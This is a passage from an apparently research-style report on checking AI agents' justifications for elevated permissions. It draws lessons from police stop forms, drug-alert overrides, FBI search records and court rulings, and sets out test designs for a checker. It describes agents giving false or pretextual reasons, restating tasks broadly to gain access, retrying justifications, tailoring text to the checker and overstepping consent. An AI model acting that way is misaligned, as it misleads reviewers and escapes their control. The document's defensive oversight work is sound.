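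Officers had ticked "furtive movements" on about 42% of forms and "high crime area" on about 55%. Some officers repeated themselves far more. In one three-month sample, an officer who made an unusually high number of stops ticked the same four boxes on 99% of forms. The text-reuse measures for agents' justifications would immediately flag such an officer, but the department didn't run this kind of check.

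Fagan also estimated how many stops lacked a legal basis, assuming that every form was accurate. He separated reasons that could justify a stop alone, such as actions suggesting a drug deal, from those that needed support. A stop counted as apparently unjustified if its form gave only one reason and that reason needed support. At least 200,000 stops fell into this category.

Ticking one more box was often enough to pass. "Furtive movements" failed alone but passed with "high crime area", although the two together give very little information. Scheindlin therefore treated the estimate as a minimum. A permission checker that counts the reasons in a justification would have the same weakness, and an agent can easily add another reason.

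The older form had given reviewers more detail. In 1999 researchers working for New York's attorney general read 15,000 stop reports and found that, even with every ambiguity resolved in the officer's favour, 15% described facts that did not amount to reasonable suspicion. The two estimates used different methods and covered different years, so they can't show that policing improved, but they do suggest that reviewers can spot an inadequate justification more easily in a written account than in a set of ticked boxes.

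Vague reasons may also hide bias. Officers ticked "furtive movements" in 48% of stops of Black people, 45% of stops of Hispanic people and 40% of stops of white people. Scheindlin saw no evidence that Black people's movements were objectively more furtive, and suggested that unconscious bias could help explain the gap.

### Whether the reasons predicted a weapon or an arrest

About 6% of the stops in the case led to an arrest and another 6% to a summons. Both outcomes were more common when officers had not ticked "furtive movements" or "high crime area". Officers frisked people in about half the stops and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks.

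Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, looked only at stops where the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon. This gave them a clear outcome to predict, which was whether the officer found a weapon. They trained a model on stops from 2009 and 2010, using information available before each stop, and applied it to 288,158 stops from the next two years. In 43% of these, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was at most 1%.

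They then built a simpler model from the 18 named reasons and circumstances on the form, along with the precinct and type of location. Each reason could only raise the predicted chance of a weapon or leave it unchanged, and only five raised it. The table shows their weights as odds, and how often officers gave each reason across all types of stop.

| Reason on the form | Share of all stops | Effect on the odds of finding a weapon |
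|---|---|---|
| Suspicious object | 2.7% | About 13 times higher |
| Sights and sounds of criminal activity | 2.3% | About 2.2 times higher |
| Suspicious bulge | 8.9% | About 1.8 times higher |
| Report from a witness or victim | 12.4% | About 1.1 times higher |
| Ongoing investigation | 12.8% | About 1.1 times higher |
| Furtive movements | About 42% | None |
| High-crime area | About 56% | None |

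The useful reasons mostly described something another person could have seen or checked, and officers gave them much less often than the others. A rule based on the first three reasons, with a different threshold for each area, would have recovered half the weapons from 8% of the stops.

The result for "high crime area" is weaker evidence against that reason than it looks, because the model already included the precinct. The strong result for "suspicious object" may overstate that reason's value. Officers completed the form after the stop, and one who had just found a knife would naturally remember a suspicious object. Agents' justifications don't have this particular problem if the system records them before the reviewer decides.

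### Who read the forms

Supervisors received the forms but checked only that officers had filled them in. Each month, every command inspected a sample of 25 forms. For the reason, inspectors recorded only whether the officer had ticked at least one box. A senior official testified that ticking "furtive movements" alone was enough to pass.

The department noticed that the notebooks lacked details. Every patrol borough failed the annual audit of notebook entries for a decade, and commanders who saw the results did not correct the problem. Scheindlin found that bad stops brought little or no discipline. But officers faced pressure to make more stops, because the department judged commanders partly on the number.

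Under these conditions, the form changed the paperwork but apparently did little to restrain the stops. Recorded stops rose from 314,000 in 2004 to 686,000 in 2011. Officers would probably have filled a blank space with stock sentences too if nobody read it, so it would be unfair to blame the tick-boxes alone.

### What happened when officers had to explain

On March 5, 2013, shortly before the trial, the department's chief of patrol ordered officers to write fuller reasons for each stop and give supervisors a copy of the notebook entry. Scheindlin gave the order little weight, calling it an untested, last-minute change. Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* later found that the order had an immediate effect.

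The study compared weapon stops just before and just after the order. Officers had been finding a weapon in a steady 3.5% or so of these stops for years. On the day of the order, that rate rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. It rose because officers made fewer stops, while the number of weapons found did not change noticeably. Estimates of the immediate fall in stops range from 31 to 121 a day, although the smallest could be due to chance.

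Mummolo found little evidence that officers kept making weak stops and recorded them differently. If they had moved weapon stops that found no weapon into other categories, those categories should have grown or yielded fewer weapons, and neither happened. The result was similar for officers in uniform, who would have found it harder to hide a stop, but he could not rule out hidden stops entirely.

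Interviews with six officers suggest that the order may have worked because officers expected a supervisor to read their explanations, however well they were written. One recalled thinking, "They're really watching us now." Fewer stops alone don't explain the improvement, because stops had already fallen sharply in 2012 without any rise in the share that produced a weapon. The study did not examine the quality of the new explanations.

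Mummolo found no evidence that the order closed the racial gaps in how often stops produced a weapon, and could not attribute later changes to it because the court ruling and a new mayor soon followed. In 2014–2017, officers still found no weapon in more than 93% of frisks, according to NYCLU (2019), a civil liberties group. That was down from 98.5% before the ruling, but the later figure depends on which stops officers chose to report.

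### Reasons for overriding drug alerts

Hospital software warns clinicians when a prescription could be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. The clinician can usually override the warning by choosing or typing a reason. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier research, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

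In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight and colleagues (2013) compared the reasons with patients' records. They chose 62 primary care clinicians who overrode interaction alerts especially often and reviewed eight overrides from each (496 in all). They judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of these, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as the alert recommended, but the records showed monitoring in only 43 (36%). In another 78 cases, clinicians said the patient had taken the drugs together before, but the reviewers found nothing in the record to confirm it.

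Some of those patients may have taken the drugs without anyone recording it, and the sample does not represent clinicians in general. The broken promises are still informative, because a promise is neither true nor false when someone writes it. An agent that writes "I will change only the 312 marked orders" makes a similar promise. A reviewer can't check it against the database in advance, but can grant access that permits only those changes.

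A poor reason for overriding a drug interaction alert rarely stops the prescription. At US Veterans Affairs hospitals, pharmacists who check orders can read these reasons. Grizzle and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, rated only 20% of the required reasons for overriding critical alerts as useful for checking orders.

Unnecessary alerts partly explain why clinicians give careless reasons for overriding them. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that 92% of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, compared with 12% for alerts about patients' kidney function. When a warning is nearly always wrong, clinicians have little reason to explain carefully why they are ignoring it. Agents whose default limits block routine work could likewise have little reason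 to justify their requests carefully. None of these studies shows that having to give a reason made prescribing safer.

### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals also have to decide who may open a patient's record. Rules that are too strict may keep a doctor from seeing vital information in an emergency, so many systems let staff override the normal limits by giving a reason. This feature is often called "break the glass". The system grants access at once, and any review happens later.

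Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the logs of a Norwegian hospital system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*. Staff used exceptional access routinely, and many of the reasons they recorded were preset or uninformative. The researchers considered the log too large to audit for misuse, so a poor reason was unlikely to be noticed. Requiring reasons added paperwork without giving the hospital a workable way to control access.

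The frequent exceptions were also a sign that the normal limits didn't match the work. If agents keep requesting the same elevated permission and reviewers keep granting it, the organisation should consider adding a narrow version of it to the agent's default access.

### Finding the reason in the data

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, searched the rest of the hospital's database for the reason an employee had opened a record, instead of asking the employee. For example, if Alice has an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her record.

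The method works in four steps:

1. Take an entry in the access log, which names an employee and a patient.
2. Look for a path through the hospital's other tables that connects them, such as an appointment, a visit or a document.
3. Turn each path into a general rule. For example, an access has an explanation if the patient had an appointment with the employee who opened the record.
4. Keep the rules that explain many accesses, and send the accesses that no rule explains to an auditor.

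A program finds the common rules, so an administrator doesn't have to write each one. Some employees, such as nurses, may have no direct link to a patient in the data, so the researchers also grouped employees who tended to open the same patients' records. A patient's appointment with a doctor could then explain why a nurse in the same group opened that patient's record.

The method explained over 94% of accesses in data from the University of Michigan Health System. Some of these were repeat accesses, where the employee had opened the same patient's record before. An earlier access is a weak explanation, because someone who looked improperly the first time would appear to have a reason the next time. The unexplained accesses would also be a lot of work for a large hospital, since a log of a million accesses could leave up to 60,000 for people to examine.

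Fabbri and LeFevre's rules, which they call "explanation templates", are useful because they don't depend on anyone's wording. For the nightly job, a rule could check for an open ticket assigned to the agent, a recorded crash and orders still marked "in progress". The generic text (A), the detailed one (B) and the standard recovery text (E) would all pass if the records supported the same request. The false account (C) would fail if the rule also required the command to match the repair.

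The method finds a possible reason, which may not be the real one. A doctor who has an appointment with a neighbour could still open the neighbour's record out of curiosity. The insincere justification (D) would pass in the same way. Some legitimate work isn't recorded in other tables, so when the method finds no explanation, reviewers should ask the person for one before accusing them of anything.

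### FBI searches for Americans' communications

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This also picks up messages from Americans who communicate with them. FBI staff may search this material for a US person (roughly, a citizen, permanent resident or American organisation) if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

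The special court that oversees the programme found in 2018 that the FBI did not keep adequate records of these searches or document the reasons for them. The court described large improper searches, including one in 2017 that used more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to FBI facilities. After an appeal, the FBI agreed in 2019 that staff would write down the factual basis for a US-person search before viewing the contents it returned.

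This rule did not end the problem. In an April 2022 opinion, the court described a search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department concluded that only eight of the identifiers used in the search had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities. FBI systems had also let staff choose from a prefilled list of common justifications, so they could easily comply with the rule without explaining the particular search.

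The FBI replaced the list with a required case-specific explanation. At around the same time, it stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, introduced new training and required a lawyer's approval for searches using 100 or more terms. The government's annual transparency reports show a steep fall:

| Year ending in November | FBI searches using US-person terms |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2.96 million |
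| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The 2021 total included about 1.9 million searches connected with a single investigation into foreign hacking. Much of the later fall probably came from the change in default settings, since staff had often searched the data without meaning to. An internal FBI audit found that the share of searches that followed the rules rose from 82% to 96%. These changes overlapped, so we can't tell from the figures how much the written explanations contributed.

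A 2024 law increased the number of people who read the explanations by requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every US-person search in advance and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. Staff who break the rules can face escalating consequences, including loss of access. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the widespread improper searching of earlier years had stopped. That finding is better evidence of changed conduct than a rise in completed forms would be.

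The inspector general also described a filtering tool that let FBI staff find particular people's communications without the system logging a search. The written explanations, approvals and audits covered only logged searches. An organisation that reviews agents' permission requests needs to look for similar gaps, such as a tool that already gives the agent the access it would otherwise have to request.

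### Where the comparison with agents fails

New York's 2013 order seems to have worked because officers expected supervisors to read their explanations and feared punishment. An agent has no career to protect, and although a reviewer's denial can stop one action, it won't necessarily affect the next session unless someone changes the agent's instructions, training or permissions. Organisations therefore can't assume that requiring longer justifications will make agents request less.

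Writing an explanation also takes time, so an officer or analyst may decide that a weak case isn't worth the trouble, even if nobody reads the result. Because an agent can write a detailed paragraph in seconds, replacing tick-boxes with free text is likely to deter agents less than people.

Fagan and Geller suggest that officers learned plausible reasons from one another over years, but thousands of agents can start using the same phrase on the day a company changes their instructions, as may have happened with OpenAI's example question. Repetition is therefore weaker evidence about any single agent, but the problem is also easier to correct because one change can reach every agent.

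Agents are easier to check in other ways. The police database held only the officer's account of each stop, and nobody could rerun the stop without the suspicious bulge. An organisation can keep an agent's commands and tool results, search its own systems for a reason as Fabbri and LeFevre did, and run the agent again with one fact changed. But permission requests often lack an outcome as clear as finding a weapon. The nightly job may start again after an agent receives far more access than it needed, so a successful repair doesn't show that the request was justified.

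## What courts and regulators accept as a reason

Courts often decide whether a written reason is good enough, and they have developed fairly precise tests for copied wording, missing logic and false motives. Schröder's *Pre-drafted template text as statement of reasons* explains that the law requires reasons because, without them, officials may decide arbitrarily or overlook relevant facts, and the people affected may struggle to understand or challenge the result.

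Most of these tests apply to the decision-maker, such as a judge, a government agency or a bank. In a permission system, the decision-maker is the reviewer. A wiretap application is closer to an agent's request, because an investigator asks someone else for a power the investigator lacks. None of the rules governs what an AI agent writes in a justification field, but a checker could borrow the tests.

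### Template approvals of detailed requests

In April and May 2017, Bulgarian prosecutors submitted seven applications to tap the phones of four suspects. Each application described the evidence, the suspect's alleged role and why investigators could not get the information any other way. The president of a specialised criminal court approved every application on the day it arrived, using a text written in advance to cover any possible case. The approvals left out the suspect's name, the phone number, the offence and the evidence, and varied only in the length of the authorisation.

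The court that later tried the suspects asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether these standard-text approvals of phone taps were lawful. In *HYA and Others* (2023), the Court held that EU law allows them on two conditions. A reader must be able to infer the precise reasons "easily and unambiguously" from the approval and the application together, and the person whose phone was tapped must be able to see the application afterwards. The judges reasoned that someone who examines a detailed application and then signs a standard text has endorsed the reasons in the application, so it would be artificial to require the same reasons again in the approval.

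The court's press release, *A decision authorising telephone tapping need not contain individualised reasons* (2023), states an exemption in its headline and the conditions for it in the text below. The conditions matter more for a permission system. If a reviewer approves the detailed justification (B) and the system stores the approval with it, an investigator can later work out why the agent got access. Making the reviewer write a separate explanation would add little. If the agent had submitted the generic text (A), the request and the approval together would still contain no reason.

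With the standard recovery text (E), both the request and the approval are templates, so the reason has to come from the database team's written procedure and the job's log, which shows what kind of crash occurred. This goes further than the EU judges did, because they considered only the application and the approval. But the same argument seems to hold if the system links the procedure and the log to the request and a reader can easily find them.

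Reading the two texts together shows which reasons were in front of the judge, but not whether the judge read them. A judge who approves an application on the day it arrives may have worked carefully on an urgent case or may have done no work at all. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies the European human rights convention, regards even a short statement of reasons as an essential safeguard, because it shows that the judge really examined the request. But it has also accepted, in relation to this same Bulgarian court, that missing individual reasons do not automatically mean the judge failed to examine the request. The EU judges left it to the national court to decide whether the seven approvals passed the test.

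### Stock reasons for keeping someone in custody

The European Court of Human Rights is stricter when a judge keeps someone in custody before trial. The judge must give relevant and sufficient reasons, and general, abstract ones are not enough. In *Buzadji v. the Republic of Moldova* (2016), local judges detained a businessman under investigation for fraud by reciting standard grounds, such as the risk that he would flee or interfere with witnesses, without showing how they applied to him. The judges rejected the prosecutor's arguments as unsupported at some hearings and accepted the same arguments at others, although nothing had apparently changed.

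An organisation could look for this kind of inconsistency in its own log. If reviewers approve a request on some days and deny it on others when the facts and justification are the same, their stated reasons can't explain the difference.

Custody decisions also come up for renewal, and a ground that was convincing in the first week may no longer apply two months later. The same is true of temporary access. Suppose the agent gets an hour of write access based on B, then asks for another hour in the same words. If it has already reset the 312 orders, the justification is now false. A request to extend access should therefore rest on a new check of the facts, however good the original justification was.

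### Copied claims in wiretap applications

US federal law requires a wiretap application to state whether investigators have tried other methods and failed, or why other methods would probably fail or be too dangerous. Courts call this the necessity requirement. It is similar to asking an agent why narrower access would not be enough.

In April 1997, after about six months of ordinary investigation, the FBI got permission to tap a phone used by Maurice Miller, a suspected drug dealer in a Los Angeles housing project. It then applied to tap phones used by Rodney Blackmon, who lived in the same project. The necessity section of the Blackmon application repeated the one from Miller's with a few changes. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority in *United States of America v. Rodney Blackmon* (2001), examined that section in two steps.

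The first step was to remove any false or misleading statements:

| Claim in the application | What the majority found in the record |
|---|---|
| Surveillance of Blackmon and his associates had been "compromised" on several occasions | No surveillance of Blackmon had failed, and informants were reporting daily on who entered his apartment |
| Informants had only "limited knowledge" of the criminal enterprise | Informants had known Blackmon for over ten years and bought drugs from him many times, and one had seen him preparing cocaine |

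The second step was to ask whether the remaining text explained why ordinary methods would not work in this investigation. It contained statements that a pen register, which records the numbers a phone dials, does not identify the speakers, and that drug dealers tell other people as little as possible. Fletcher concluded that such statements "would be true of any narcotics investigation". Describing a method's general limits does not explain why they matter in a particular case. The majority ruled that the wiretap evidence should be suppressed and reversed the lower court's judgment.

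Fletcher also objected to how broadly the FBI had described its goal, which was to identify every member of the organisation and prosecute each of them for everything they had done. No ordinary method could achieve that, so a wiretap would be necessary in every case. An agent can likewise make elevated permissions seem necessary by restating its task more broadly. If it was told to reset 312 marks, it might say it has to make sure the orders system is completely healthy, which might require write access to every table even though the reset does not. A checker should therefore take the task from the engineer's instruction and ignore the agent's version of it.

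Fletcher's two steps work well on the nightly-job examples. Once a checker removes the false claim that the orders are duplicates, all that remains in C is that the run stopped and the account is read-only, and neither fact is a reason to delete anything. B passes because the stuck orders are specific to this case. If the agent copied B after the second crash without changing 312 to 87, it would repeat the FBI's mistake.

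Judge Wardlaw dissented, arguing that neither statement was false and that the application itself disclosed nearly every fact the majority had used against it, including what the informant had seen. She also pointed to specific obstacles, such as lookouts on bicycles with walkie-talkies and an apartment deep inside the housing project. Experienced judges can evidently disagree about whether a document is boilerplate, so an organisation shouldn't expect its reviewers always to agree.

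Later decisions tolerated shared wording when the application also contained specific facts. In 2002, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had decided *Blackmon*, considered an application that drew on earlier wiretaps of other phones. It called any boilerplate immaterial because the investigators had explained the shortcomings of every available informant and why they needed to tap this phone. *United States v. Rodriguez* (2005) similarly held that specific facts can support standard language. In *United States v. Chiprez* (2009), the Ninth Circuit distinguished *Blackmon* because that case involved false statements and omissions.

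These outcomes suggest that a high word-overlap score is a reason to check whether the copied claims are true in the new case, but shouldn't be enough on its own to deny the request.

### One stock sentence with two outcomes

In disability benefit cases, one appeals court reviewed the same template twice in a year and reached opposite results. The template was one of the standard passages that the US Social Security Administration had drafted for the judges who decide its claims. Judges used it to reject claimants' accounts of their symptoms "to the extent they are inconsistent with the above residual functional capacity assessment". Residual functional capacity is the agency's term for what work a person can still do.

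Christine Bjornson had undergone about nine brain and spinal operations and testified that she spent most of each day lying down because of severe headaches. In *Christine Bjornson v. Michael Astrue* (2012), Judge Posner found that the template's reasoning was backwards. A judge has to decide whether to believe a claimant before working out what job she can do, but the template based that decision on a conclusion about what job she could do. When the appeal judges asked the government's lawyer what the template meant, he admitted that he did not know.

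The rest of the decision did not make up for it. One doctor had written that Bjornson had to "sit or lie down several times per day". The disability judge took this to mean she could do a job that let her sit or stand at will, although few office jobs let people lie down. He also counted her driving and shopping against her without considering that she had one or two good days a week. The appeals court sent the case back.

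Later that year, in *Robert Filus v. Michael Astrue* (2012), Judge Wood criticised the same sentence but let the decision stand because the judge under review had also given reasons based on the evidence. Filus, a former truck driver with back pain, did household chores and took no pain medication. Wood called the template harmless where a judge has otherwise explained the conclusion adequately. The Seventh Circuit, which decided both cases, later applied this rule to another stock phrase, "not entirely credible". The claimant in that case had worked for years despite back pain and quit only when his supervisor gave him more physical work.

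A checker could likewise delete every stock sentence from a justification and judge what is left. This would remove all of A but also all of E, so the checker would need to exempt wording that belongs to an approved procedure and look for the reason in the file, as in *HYA*.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court decided which reasons count when someone challenges a government decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, was supervising the reorganisation of a utility company. Managers bought shares during the reorganisation, and the commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. It based this refusal on rules that courts had developed about managers' duties.

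The Supreme Court found that those rules did not support the decision. The commission's lawyers also defended it by citing the commission's experience with reorganisations, but the court would not consider that argument because the commission had not relied on it at the time. Under what lawyers now call the Chenery rule, a court judges an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

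An agency can still decide the matter again. The commission did so, reached the same result and based its explanation on its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

Government lawyers have not always followed the rule. In *Spiva v. Astrue* (2010), the court complained that lawyers defending benefit denials often relied heavily on evidence the original judge had apparently not used. Posner found that the government also broke the rule in Bjornson's case by arguing that medical evidence from after June 2005 was irrelevant, although the disability judge had ruled that it could be considered.

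*HYA* fits this approach because the prosecutors' detailed applications existed before the judge signed anything. The EU judges contrasted it with *Dragojević v. Croatia* (2015), in which the human rights court considered whether later rulings could make up for poorly reasoned surveillance orders and found a violation of the right to privacy. A reason from elsewhere in the file may be acceptable if it was there when the judge decided, but a reason supplied after a challenge is much less convincing.

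A permission system should therefore save the justification and evidence when the decision is made, and prevent the agent or a summariser from improving them later. If new facts emerge, the agent can make a new request. A government agency may take months to reconsider a decision, but an AI agent can produce another justification in seconds and keep trying until one succeeds, so the reviewer should be able to see the earlier attempts.

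### Connecting the facts to the choice

A reason may be true and recorded at the right time but still not support the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required an agency to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

US car safety regulators had ordered manufacturers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. They expected about 60% of new cars to have airbags, but by 1981 it was clear that manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly of a type people could easily detach. The regulators decided that the safety benefits were too uncertain and cancelled the whole requirement.

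All nine justices found the explanation inadequate because the regulators had not considered requiring airbags, which would have avoided the problem of detachable belts. Five justices also faulted the regulators for not addressing a difference between automatic and ordinary belts. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so laziness would tend to increase its use.

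An agent that uses B to ask for write access to every table makes a similar mistake, because it cites the stuck orders without explaining why it skipped updating a single column. An agency doesn't have to discuss every conceivable alternative, but airbags were hard to ignore because the existing rule already allowed them. A checker could apply the same limit by asking the agent only about narrower permissions that the system already offers.

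*State Farm* lists other faults, including relying on factors the law does not allow and giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence. C has the second fault because the orders database contradicts it.

Judges usually apply this standard with some deference and don't substitute their own preferred policy. That seems too generous for a permission checker. The checker must decide whether the agent should have access, so a merely rational argument for granting it may not be enough.

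### When the stated reason is a pretext

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the closest legal counterpart to D, whose facts are correct but did not prompt the request. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 US census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

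The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts, found that the evidence in front of Ross could reasonably support adding the question. A differently composed majority then rejected the decision because the reason appeared "contrived". The sequence of events was important:

1. Ross began taking steps to restore the question about a week after he took office. Nothing in the record from that period suggested an interest in the Voting Rights Act.
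2. His staff looked for another part of the government to request the data. They first tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces that law.
3. When this failed, they looked into whether Ross could add the question without any request.
4. The Justice Department's civil rights division became involved only later, and the voting-rights explanation came with it.

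Roberts wrote that officials often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and that a court may not reject a decision just because of that. Judges also don't normally inquire into an official's thinking without strong evidence of bad faith. But in this case the mismatch between the explanation and the record was too large to ignore, so the court sent the matter back to the department. The government soon dropped the question. Justice Thomas objected that the court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

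A checker with the agent's full transcript could look for a similar sequence. B's agent found the stuck orders first, but D's agent looked for them only after it had decided to ask for write access. This order doesn't prove that D's reason is false, because a competent engineer may also guess the remedy before checking the facts. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had tried several reasons before settling on one, as Ross's staff tried several departments.

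The court was investigating people who could testify and who had an apparent reason to conceal their purpose. But an agent may simply produce the explanation that fits best when it reaches the justification field, so a checker that finds a mismatch should report that the stated reason doesn't fit the request's history, without calling it a lie.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a rule called Regulation B require US lenders who refuse someone credit to give specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, because even a true and plausible reason is unacceptable if it played no part in the decision. An explanation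 like D would therefore fail.

Regulation B allows generic wording. A lender can write "length of residence" and need not explain how or why that counted against the applicant, so the same three words may fit thousands of refusals. But a lender cannot give its internal standards or an insufficient score as the reason, because the applicant would not learn from either which facts mattered. The rule's sample forms list common reasons, but a lender may not just tick the closest one. A lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

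For lenders that use a points system, the commentary describes two acceptable ways of finding the main reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other the average for all applicants. Here is an invented example in which the pass mark is 100:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
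|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 127 |

The applicant lost the most points on length of residence (15) when compared with people who only just passed, but on payment history (25) when compared with everyone. Both answers come from the real calculation, and the lender could properly list either factor first. An accurate account of a decision therefore doesn't always have a single main reason, and an agent's justification isn't necessarily unfaithful just because another reason could have come first.

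According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, whereas in *Floyd* an extra ticked box could make a weak police form look adequate. When a lender uses an automated score followed by human judgment, the reasons it gives must come from the stage at which it refused the application. A permission system with a fast filter and a slower reviewer could follow the same rule when explaining a denial to an agent.

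The CFPB issued two guidance documents on how this duty applies to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they use models too complex for the lenders themselves to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with vague or inaccurate reasons. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, it would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history".

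The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the act and Regulation B. The 2023 circular itself stated that such documents impose no legal requirements. As of August 2026, the notes to the sample forms still contained the warning against ticking the closest reason. The CFPB's amendments to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the duty to give reasons. They cover discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes.

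From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Seeing the data would help customers catch a false reason like C.

### Explaining an automated decision in the EU

EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor in an automated assessment, and did not adequately explain how it reached that rating.

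In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice required such a company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. Neither the algorithm nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, because most people could not understand either.

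The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is the idea behind the counterfactual test. A reviewer could apply it to a denial by telling the agent, "I would approve this for the 312 marked orders, but not for the whole table."

The ruling also requires companies that want to keep their methods secret to give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An organisation might want a similar arrangement if it worries that agents will write their justifications to fit the reviewer's exact rules. An auditor could see the rules in full, while the agent would learn only the reason for each denial.

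A good explanation doesn't establish that the decision was correct. SmarterArticles describes work by three researchers in Germany who showed mathematically that the most popular methods for explaining models can't reveal whether a particular decision was wrong. The reader still has to check the data.

### Questions a checker could borrow

The rulings and rules translate fairly easily into questions about a permission request. The last column applies them to the nightly job.

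| Question | Borrowed from | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader find the reason in the request, the approval and the records linked to them? | *HYA* | A, and E if the log shows a different kind of crash |
| Without its false claims, does the text still explain why this case needs the access? | *Blackmon* | A and C |
| Without its stock sentences, is any reason left? | *Bjornson* and *Filus* | A |
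| Did the reviewer have this reason before deciding? | *Chenery* | Any justification that someone improved afterwards |
| Do the facts support this much access, or would an available narrower option do? | *State Farm* | A and C, and B or D if the agent asks for every table |
| Does the history of the request fit the stated reason? | *Department of Commerce* | Possibly D |
| Did this factor actually count, or is it only the closest acceptable one? | Regulation B | D, if the agent's real reason can be established |
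| Which change in the facts would change the request or the decision? | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | A |

A checker can answer most of these questions from the justification, the system's records and the time of each entry. Answering the questions from *Department of Commerce* and Regulation B also requires the agent's transcript or repeated runs, so an organisation might reserve those questions for audits and high-risk requests.

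The legal consequences differ too, and a checker could copy that. The judges in *Blackmon* threw out evidence the FBI had obtained with a misleading application, while the courts in *Bjornson* and *Department of Commerce* sent the decisions back so the agencies could give better reasons. If a permission request depends on a false claim, the reviewer should deny the request and investigate how the agent came to make the claim. If the facts are right but support less access than the agent requested, the reviewer can offer a narrower permission.

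## Testing a checker and its effect on agents

An organisation that builds a checker from these questions needs to know how often the checker will be wrong. It also has to keep testing the checker once it is in use, because agents trained or selected on its score may learn to tailor their justifications to it.

### Pairing the same text with different cases

If a test set contained only good requests with good justifications and bad requests with bad ones, a checker could pass by recognising good writing. To prevent this, the tester should attach each kind of justification both to requests that deserve approval and to requests that don't:

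| Justification | Should be granted | Should be refused |
|---|---|---|
| A: generic | Reset the marks on the 312 stuck orders | The same command, but the engineer has said to leave the orders alone until noon |
| B: specific, true, relevant | As for A | As for A |
| C: specific but false | Reset the marks | Delete the orders |
| D: true, but not the motive | As for A | As for A |
| E: standard, for a routine request | Reset the marks after a crash of the approved kind | The same command after a crash caused by a full disk |

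Each text appears once in each column, so a checker that reads only the text gets exactly half the decisions right. Siu and colleagues score their paired tasks more strictly, counting a pair only when the model gets both halves right. Under that rule, a checker that reads only the text scores zero, as does one that approves or refuses everything.

C appears in the "granted" column because an agent can give a false reason for access it does need. Each item therefore needs two labels, one for whether the task warrants the access and one for whether the justification is substantive. The organisation may still want the agent to correct C before granting access. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* creates items like C by telling a model to answer a question correctly but explain the answer wrongly, without hinting at the error.

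A checker that reads only the text should treat B and D alike. If it tells them apart, the test set probably contains an accidental clue, for example because one model wrote all the D texts.

Crossing two factors also shows how much each contributes to the errors. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, varies whether the agent has permission and whether it has the information it needs. When the agent had to ask, missing permission lowered accuracy by 11 to 25 percentage points, depending on the scoring rule, and missing information by 12 to 29. Agents did worst when both were missing.

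The two halves of a pair must differ only in the feature being tested, because small changes can have large effects. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), removing a statement of what the user had consented to raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1% of runs.

### Labels and agreement between annotators

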